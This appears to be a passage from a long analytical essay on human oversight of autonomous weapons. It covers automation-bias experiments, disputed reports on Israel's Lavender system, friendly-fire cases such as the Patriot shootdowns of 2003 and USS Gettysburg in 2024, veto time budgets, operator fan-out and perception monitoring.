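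The distinction helps to diagnose why an approver performs badly. Suppose two people each reject only 30% of wrong nominations. The first also rejects 5% of the right ones, so her d′ is 1.1 and she has trouble telling the two apart. The second rejects only about one in a thousand of the right ones, so his d′ is 2.5. He can tell them apart well but accepts nearly everything. If both were told to be more careful and began rejecting 80% of the wrong nominations, she would also reject about 39% of the right ones, while he would reject about 5%. Automation bias could take either form, because trusting the machine may make someone look less closely or approve despite doubts.

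In changed conditions, the attentive approver would face about 98 wrong nominations. If she still rejected 80% of them, about 20 wrongful attacks would go ahead, as many as the weapon would make unsupervised in familiar conditions. An 80% rejection rate is probably optimistic, because the fog that misleads the software also obscures her view.

### What experiments have found

The rates in these tables are invented. Researchers have studied how people actually respond to wrong advice from a machine, mostly with volunteers who have never worked in a targeting cell.

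An early test concerned the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy was developing a version that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike could involve as many as 128 missiles, and the designers had to decide whether software should recommend which one to divert to a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested such recommendations on 64 students from a systems engineering class. The students trained for about an hour and a half, passed a quiz and then worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. Each did one round with the software's ranking of three candidate missiles and one without it. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had received intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account.

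The ranking made the students faster, whether or not it was right. It didn't make them more accurate overall, and students given a wrong ranking did significantly worse than those given a correct one. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the ranking could promote automation bias. In their next prototype, they kept the automatic search for missiles that could reach the target but removed the recommendations.

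This evidence is modest because each student made one decision with the ranking, and the decision was about which missile to use, not whether the target was lawful. As Cummings and Guerlain say, the test doesn't establish that the ranking caused the errors. Sharkey cites Cummings's Tomahawk work against level 3. In this version, though, the students picked from a ranked list, as at level 2, so if the result counts against approval, it also counts against choosing from a list.

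#### When there is nothing to check

The effects are much larger when people can't verify the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a simulated drone mission, first showing them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for about two thirds of a second with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One image came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, a robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that it agreed or disagreed at random.

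When the robot disagreed with them, 135 undergraduates reversed their identifications in 58.3% of cases. In a second experiment, 423 American adults online did so in 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the undergraduates after the robot disagreed, and from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, among the online group. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their identifications in 65.1% of cases when the machine showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% when it was a talking humanoid.

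Participants were selective about deferring to the robot. They were more likely to change their answer if they had initially been wrong or felt unsure, and they were more reluctant to reclassify a civilian as an enemy than the reverse. But they couldn't look at the evidence again because the symbol was gone. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and deferring is reasonable for someone who believes that.

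Holbrook and colleagues say that their task, a test of memory for symbols, bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets. The two are very different, but the task does resemble the position of an operator who sees only an icon and a label, and who can either trust the machine or refuse without a specific reason.

#### When people can see for themselves

Another pair of experiments used visual tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was an AI or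 a human analyst, had finished testing or was still being tested, and was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed theirs in about 20% of cases. The rate peaked at 25% for people who knew a little and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident, in this case in the machine.

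A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had no good reason to prefer their own opinion. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

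*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test on military decision-makers. In May 2025, the researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

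That large gap is some evidence that military education helps, but it could also reflect who goes to West Point. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. They scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

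Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. They found it in 44% of cadet trials and 45% of public ones. They analysed 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. If so, the result is a poor measure of how often an approver would refuse a correct nomination, which is the second number needed to calculate d′.

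The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as having "undergone extensive testing" as for one described as still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Their instructors would want them to trust a tested adviser more, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. This should worry anyone who buys targeting software, because a crew told that its software passed extensive tests might trust it just as readily in conditions that the tests never covered.

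#### From volunteers to trained crews

None of these participants belonged to a trained weapon crew using its own equipment. Crews know their systems, can ask colleagues and are accountable for the result, all of which should make them more careful. The cadets' results also suggest this. But professional training doesn't remove the problem. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with an advice system did better than those without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

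Other differences suggest that real approvers may do worse than these volunteers. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the advice, while an approver gets the nomination first. The experimenters also made the advice wrong about half the time. A good weapon in a suitable area is wrong much less often, which makes people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. In the earlier example, where half the vehicles in the area are military, about one nomination in fifty is wrong, so an approver could accept every nomination for an hour without making a mistake.

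Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks and stop to ask permission. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also lose practice at the task itself, which makes them less able to spot errors. This evidence comes mostly from programmers and other civilian users, but approving attacks involves much the same routine of reading a request and pressing a button.

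People may be harder to sway on moral questions than on visual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. One called the system useful for intelligence but not for advice. Participants' written comments aren't always a guide to what people do under pressure, however. An operator could also think hard about whether an attack on a military truck is justified, yet accept without question that the vehicle is a military truck.

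All these experiments tested what psychologists call errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. None tested errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. For example, an approver might fail to stop an attack because the software never detected a bystander.

### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The most disputed account of approval in practice comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that helped identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said they treated its output almost as an order early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew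 the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

The Israel Defense Forces denied this account, saying they did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

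Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because officers may skip independent checks that the rules require, and six officers may not represent a whole army. The officers' account implies that approvers weren't really checking, whereas Kahn and colleagues' account implies that commanders chose a threshold that let more doubtful names through, so even careful approvers would have faced more wrong nominations.

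If the 20-second check happened as the officer described it, it could reveal that a woman or child had been nominated, but not whether a man was a fighter. The law requires distinguishing fighters from other men, and the check's d′ for that distinction would be close to zero, so spending more time on the same check wouldn't have helped.

Lavender nominated people for attack, and aircrews struck them later with ordinary munitions after human officers had given approval, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It is relevant here because the approver's job is the same whether the nomination comes from a database or a drone, and because other armies are speeding up the same process. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which finds targets in imagery and other data, used 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000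 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Software presumably does some of the 2003 staff's work better, but others on that staff may have been in a position to notice that something was wrong.

### When people misidentify targets themselves

Human approval also has a poor record. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who later worked on the Tomahawk study, gives two examples in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019).

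On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq came across two helicopters. The pilots took them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, British, French and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel, and all 26 people on board died. A controller on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on that aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

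The pilots in that case had little time, but the planners had plenty in May 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The bomb killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the mistake. Teams of analysts usually prepare such attacks days or weeks ahead, and a senior official approves them after consulting lawyers. But several layers of approval don't help much against a common-cause error like this one, in which people all relied on the same coordinates.

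Cummings argues against relying on human control at the last moment, because stress, hurry and incomplete information make people likely to err. She thinks human judgement matters most earlier, when commanders decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. In 2019 she considered computer vision far too unreliable to identify moving or unexpected targets. But she argues that if a weapon were shown to identify them better than people do, armed forces would be obliged to use it. She proposes strict certification to establish whether a weapon meets that standard.

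People also make mistakes by overruling a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

These cases show that human approval can fail badly, but they don't show that the attacks would have been less likely without it. An autonomous weapon with the same coordinates would have hit the same embassy. Over Iraq, good software might have told a Black Hawk from a Hind where the pilots couldn't, but the most important fact was that the helicopters had permission to be there. That wasn't visible in any image, but a person could have found it out by asking the right colleague.

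Ramos, the former platoon leader who authorised fire on the wrong position in 2009, draws a similar conclusion from his own mistake. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still leave the decision to a person, because soldiers use behaviour and context to judge what someone is doing, such as whether a figure at a window is hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. In his version, the person forms a view first and the machine checks their reasoning, which reverses the usual roles and avoids some of the problems of approval.

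Ramos also recalls telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three purposes: preventing unlawful attacks, making someone accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent, not a machine, decides matters of life and death. On this view, approval has value even if it prevents few errors. That seems right if the approver could have detected the mistake, but an approver who had only 20 seconds and an icon to judge from would mostly be taking the blame for a mistake she could not have detected.

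Amoroso and Tamburrini, unlike Sharkey, don't reject approval outright. By default, they want a person to choose the target, as at levels 1 and 2, but they would accept approval alone in two cases. The first is when planners have already selected a military objective that they know and can map with reasonable certainty. The second is when the setting is simple and a person has confirmed that no civilians are there. They want more human control if a weapon loiters, operates in a swarm or relies on learned decision-making.

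This is a sensible way to divide the cases, but the first exception is safe only if somebody checks the map against a source that its makers didn't use. Planners in 1999 mistakenly believed they had a known military objective at a mapped location. The second exception depends on the confirmation still being true when the weapon arrives. In the lorry example, that means trusting an 80-second-old picture of an empty road.

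## Stopping an attack that the weapon has begun

A weapon subject to a human veto attacks unless a person stops it in time. Supervision can therefore fail because the supervisor gets to a mistake too late, even if she would have recognised it.

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that people can meet their legal duties only if they have enough information about an attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does. He doesn't think the law requires that people be able to recall every weapon, since armies already use mines, and missiles that nobody can steer after launch. But he counts "runaway failure", in which a weapon goes wrong and nobody can intervene, among the risks particular to autonomous weapons.

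### The time budget

The supervisor can stop the attack only between the machine's decision to attack and the point when the effect becomes irreversible. In that time, the picture has to reach her, she has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide to act, and her command has to reach the weapon and take effect.

*margin = time available − (transmission + noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping)*

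The drone from the earlier examples is flying at 25 metres a second. The delays in the table are invented and are the same in both cases.

| | Drone selects a target 2 km away | Drone selects a target 500 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Time before impact | 80 s | 20 s |
| Picture reaches the supervisor | 1 s | 1 s |
| She notices a problem | 5 s | 5 s |
| She understands it | 15 s | 15 s |
| She decides | 5 s | 5 s |
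| Command arrives and the drone turns away | 4 s | 4 s |
| Margin | +50 s | −10 s |

The delays add up to 30 seconds, in which the drone covers 750 metres. If it selects a target closer than that, she can't stop the attack, however good her judgement is.

The margin is positive only if she notices the problem quickly. Noticing takes five seconds only if she is already watching the right screen. If she is busy elsewhere and takes a minute, the delays total 85 seconds and the drone hits the target 5 seconds before she could have stopped it. A faster radio link would save only about a second. No amount of time would protect a bystander who doesn't appear on her screen.

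### The Tornado

The best-documented failures involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

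Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but reversed this after the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated for people to direct each step.

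On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the Tornado a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to do so in self-defence.

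The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its lack of an identification signal. The criteria for such missiles covered types available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot battery could query one encrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used.

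The crew also had little else to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. It found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

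According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, so this looks more like approving an engagement than having a veto over one, but Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. Either way, a minute was long enough to act on the symbol but probably too short to find out, through a relay, whose aircraft it was. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence.

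### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In effect, a person now had to approve an attack rather than veto it, because nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found one of the F/A-18s and destroyed it, killing the pilot,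 Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which a battery and the command centre both mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. If they were all misreading the same radar return, as seems likely, the second battery's report added very little evidence that there was a missile.

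The accounts therefore disagree on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the only protection left was to veto the engagement by stopping the interceptor in flight, and the director didn't know he needed to. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping it, because the board thought he had enough evidence after the launch. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

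A crew that believes a missile is incoming also has strong reasons not to stop the attack. Slides from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) give the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes, and detection and tracking use up part of that. According to the slides, letting a missile through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

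### What the investigators recommended

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained how this could happen with software that was rarely wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but friendly aircraft were so common that, as with the lorries on the road, even this low rate meant that a large share of the attacks were on friendly aircraft. The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

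*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft. The Army didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training didn't include warnings about it. An Army inquiry criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. The Army also admitted, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

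The Board recommended more operator control over major actions, and new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted better identification equipment, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command asked for a check of every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way it could fail. The U.S. Army acted on some of this. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that identifies and classifies aircraft better.

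Most of these measures reduce false alarms or give the crew something to check them against, but few give anyone more time. The most drastic change required the Air Force to authorise each Patriot engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get authorisation when the target is a ballistic missile, so this in effect took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, so it is unknown what harm the change would have done.

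In 2017 Hawley still wasn't satisfied. By then crews learned to question the system's classifications, but their training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script.

### Why people miss the moment to intervene

The general responsible for Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had studied such boredom since the 1940s, when British radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse.

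Reliable automation makes the problem worse because people stop expecting errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simulator performed other flying tasks while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, and about 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

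The participants in that experiment were not professional crews, and missing a simulated engine fault put no lives at risk. But their automation failed far more often than Patriot did. Someone supervising a reliable weapon might never have seen it make a serious mistake before having to stop one.

Once the supervisor has noticed a problem, she still has to understand the situation. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who does a task herself builds this up as she works, while one who only watches may have to start from scratch when the alarm sounds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured a similar delay in 26 drivers, who took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over from a self-driving car in a simulator when there was no emergency. The slowest would have used up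 all 20 seconds in the table, even though the car had told them when to act, which a supervisor with a veto often has to realise for herself.

An operator who doubts whether to intervene also loses time. Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect people to hesitate before overriding a machine that is usually better than they are, and to hesitate more as it improves. They want armed forces to encourage justified interventions and hold people responsible for unjustified ones. These aims conflict when there are only seconds to act, since letting the machine continue may feel safer than risking blame for stopping it.

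One example given of a good intervention is the Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming nuclear strike, which turned out to be a false alarm, although his computer rated the data as highly reliable. He prevented a response by withholding a report, so his hesitation favoured safety. When a supervisor has to veto an attack to stop it, the same hesitation lets the attack go ahead.

#### Five minutes on the Red Sea

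A more recent case shows that a trained organisation can be slow to stop shooting. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at two of them within about a minute. The crew of the first ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

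Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation into USS Gettysburg's shooting down of a Navy F/A-18. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," and word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the ship ignored or didn't hear other calls to cease fire. The ship's identification equipment and data link had been failing for weeks, and those on watch didn't know the identification system was down. The investigators found that the ship's captain had lost track of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

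The captain of the *Gettysburg* had decided to fire, so this wasn't an autonomous attack, and the confusion came from people as much as from machines. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes this to too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up firmly when they see a mistake. But the delay is relevant to any veto, because both missiles were in the air within about a minute and the order to stop took five minutes, too late for either aircraft. If the ship had been choosing its own targets, it could have kept firing during those five minutes.

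### One person and several weapons

Armies want each operator to supervise several weapons, which leaves less attention for each weapon. Robotics researchers estimate the fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can handle, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it before turning to the next.

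*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If a drone can fly for 120 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or 5. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator has time to attend to four others. The formula assumes that the drones are alike and need attention one at a time, and that the operator switches between them instantly and doesn't tire. If she needs 10 seconds at each switch to recall what the drone is doing, the interaction time rises to 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 4.

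A veto puts a much tighter limit on neglect time, because a drone that flies well for two minutes may select the wrong target after one. In the 2-kilometre example, everything except noticing takes 25 of the 80 seconds, so the operator can safely look away for at most 55. The fan-out is then 55 ÷ 30 + 1, or 2.8, so she can supervise two drones. In the 500-metre example she can't look away at all, and the formula gives a fan-out of 1. Even one drone is too many in that case, because she needs 25 seconds and has only 20.

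Weapons supervised by one operator are also likely to attack at the same time. A group of enemy vehicles coming into view, for example, can trigger every drone in a swarm. Suppose the operator supervises five drones that all select targets 2 kilometres away at the same moment. She needs 20 seconds to understand and decide on each attack, and the picture delay, noticing and stopping add 10 seconds to the total. She could stop the first drone after 30 seconds, the second after 50 and the third after 70. Stopping the fourth would take 90 seconds, so it and the fifth would hit their targets before she could stop them.

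### Has human control of air defence become meaningless?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that cases like Patriot reflect a wider change. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems involved in shooting down civilian or friendly military aircraft. In their view, human control has become meaningless in two senses. Operators can't deliberate at the speed and complexity at which these systems work, and each new automated function has left them with less to decide. Bode and Watts see operators as having little to do most of the time but an impossibly hard job in a crisis.

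Bode and Watts worry more about the precedent such systems set. They think decades of military use have created an unspoken norm that a passive supervisor counts as adequate control. Diplomats could then agree to require "meaningful human control" when existing practice has already made the phrase empty. Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around it, and that they be able to question its decisions and abort an attack.

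Defenders of these systems reply that there is often no slower alternative. The missile in the earlier example reaches a ship 50 seconds after the radar detects it, and several may arrive together. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that a mass missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation and that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. Air-defence weapons also work in narrower settings than a drone over a city and have fewer kinds of object to confuse. Bode and Watts accept that militaries operate them within controlled limits.

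The United States makes a more principled objection. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), its delegation to the Geneva talks argued that people can build their judgement into an automated system beforehand. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait had to rely on other people's built-in judgements about what an anti-radiation missile looks like, and those judgements were wrong for Iraq.

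Bode and Watts's evidence also has limits. They studied failures, and a successful veto seldom leads to a public inquiry, so their cases can't show how often operators stop a mistaken attack. In one of the four cases, that of the *Vincennes*, the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. It therefore isn't clear that more human control would have saved the passengers.

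The reply about speed and narrow settings applies to fewer cases than its supporters suggest. It is convincing for a warship under missile attack in waters that civilian aircraft avoid. It is much weaker for Patriot in 2003, when crews had just as little time and the airspace was full of friendly aircraft. Lack of time explains why a crew can't check every target, but it doesn't make the unchecked targets any more likely to be hostile.

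## Monitoring how the weapon interprets its surroundings

A crew that can't check every target may still be able to check the software that picks them. In perception monitoring, the supervisor judges whether the weapon can still distinguish lorries from military trucks, rather than whether it should attack a particular lorry. If it can't, she withdraws some or all of its permission to attack. Her decision applies to every later vehicle, so it can be worth spending five minutes on even when each attack takes only 80 seconds. The drawback is that the weapon continues attacking until she decides.

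### What the supervisor does

The supervisor starts with a display of everything the software has detected, with labels, scores and tracks drawn over the raw image. The display has to include the objects that the software has classified as harmless. If it shows only nominated targets, the supervisor cannot see that the software has missed a crowd at a bus stop.

She compares this picture with independent information of the kind an approver also needs, such as footage from a colour camera on another aircraft or her own knowledge that the weekly market closes at six. Two sources are independent here if whatever misleads one probably won't mislead the other.

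The supervisor can also check how the weapon labels objects that nobody wants to attack. If she knows that the vehicles in a depot are buses and the weapon labels one in ten of them as military, she has found the fault before it harms anyone. An approver sees only the targets that the weapon nominates, and so cannot make this check.

One wrong label is weak evidence of a wider problem, so the supervisor looks for signs of a common cause, such as several errors on the same type of vehicle or stretch of road. Some warning signs are visible without an outside source, for example a sudden rise in the number of targets, or a vehicle whose label flickers between "bus" and "tank".

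When something looks wrong, the supervisor can narrow the weapon's permissions (for example, to tracked vehicles only), require approval for each attack, change the mission by moving the weapon to another height or area, or stop the weapon altogether. It usually makes sense to suspend attacks as soon as she suspects a problem and look for the cause afterwards. A pause may let an enemy vehicle through, which can lead to deaths on her own side, but she can reverse it at any time, unlike an attack.

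### An evening on the road

Suppose drones with infrared cameras patrol the road from the earlier examples, where ten vehicles pass each minute and 20 in every 1,000 are lawful targets. All afternoon the drones flag about two vehicles in every 50, and about half of the flags are right. After sunset the road surface cools, and refrigerated lorries start leaving the market. In the images that trained the software, a hot patch above the cab appeared mostly on military trucks. The lorries' cooling units produce the same patch, so the software labels many of them "military truck", with scores as high as before.

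Over the next five minutes, 50 vehicles pass and the drones flag about six, about five of them wrongly. The supervisor notices the increase in flags, but a convoy could also explain it. She compares the pictures of the flagged vehicles and sees that four have the same box-shaped body and the same hot patch. A colour camera on another aircraft shows a supermarket's name on one of them. She suspends all attacks, but a drone in its last four seconds of flight still hits its target.

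A simple counting rule gives a rough estimate of whether she would notice within five minutes. Suppose she must stop the weapon whenever it flags six or more vehicles in a batch of 50. If each vehicle is flagged independently of the others, the first batch after sunset has a 54% chance of triggering the rule. In familiar conditions only about 1.2% of batches trigger it, but over 20 batches the chance of at least one needless stop is 22%. Lowering the threshold to five flags raises the chance of a stop in the first batch after sunset to 71%, and the chance of a needless stop over 20 familiar batches to 59%. A person looking at the pictures might do better than this rule by spotting the lorries after three or four, but she might also be busy with something else for ten minutes.

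Her next action matters as much as its timing. The table assumes that the lorries account for all the extra wrong flags, that half of the lawful targets are also shaped like lorries, and that any approver rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 5% of right ones. The totals cover all 1,000 vehicles.

| Response after 50 vehicles | Wrongful attacks | Lawful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 19 |
| Forbid attacks on anything shaped like a lorry | about 24 | about 10 |
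| Require approval for each attack | about 24 | about 18 |
| Forbid attacks on lorry shapes and require approval for the rest | about 9 | about 10 |
| Stop the weapon | about 5 | about 1 |

When approval is required, an approver who misses one in five still lets through about 19 of the 93 wrong nominations that follow. Stopping prevents far more wrongful attacks but also gives up nearly all the lawful ones. If the military trucks are carrying ammunition to a battle, a commander may have good reason to prefer the combined restriction.

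### Where the idea comes from

Several authors have proposed parts of this design, mostly as one control among several. A 2015 article in Defense One borrows the idea of circuit breakers from stock exchanges, where regulators introduced them after the "flash crash" of 2010 to halt trading when prices plunge. The article suggests "human circuit breakers" to halt an autonomous system that begins to fail, along with "human firewalls" against hacking. The circuit breakers are meant for every kind of failure, not only misperception. The article argues that testers can prepare a system only for the risks they know about. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a report on data and autonomous systems for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly calls the ways such systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

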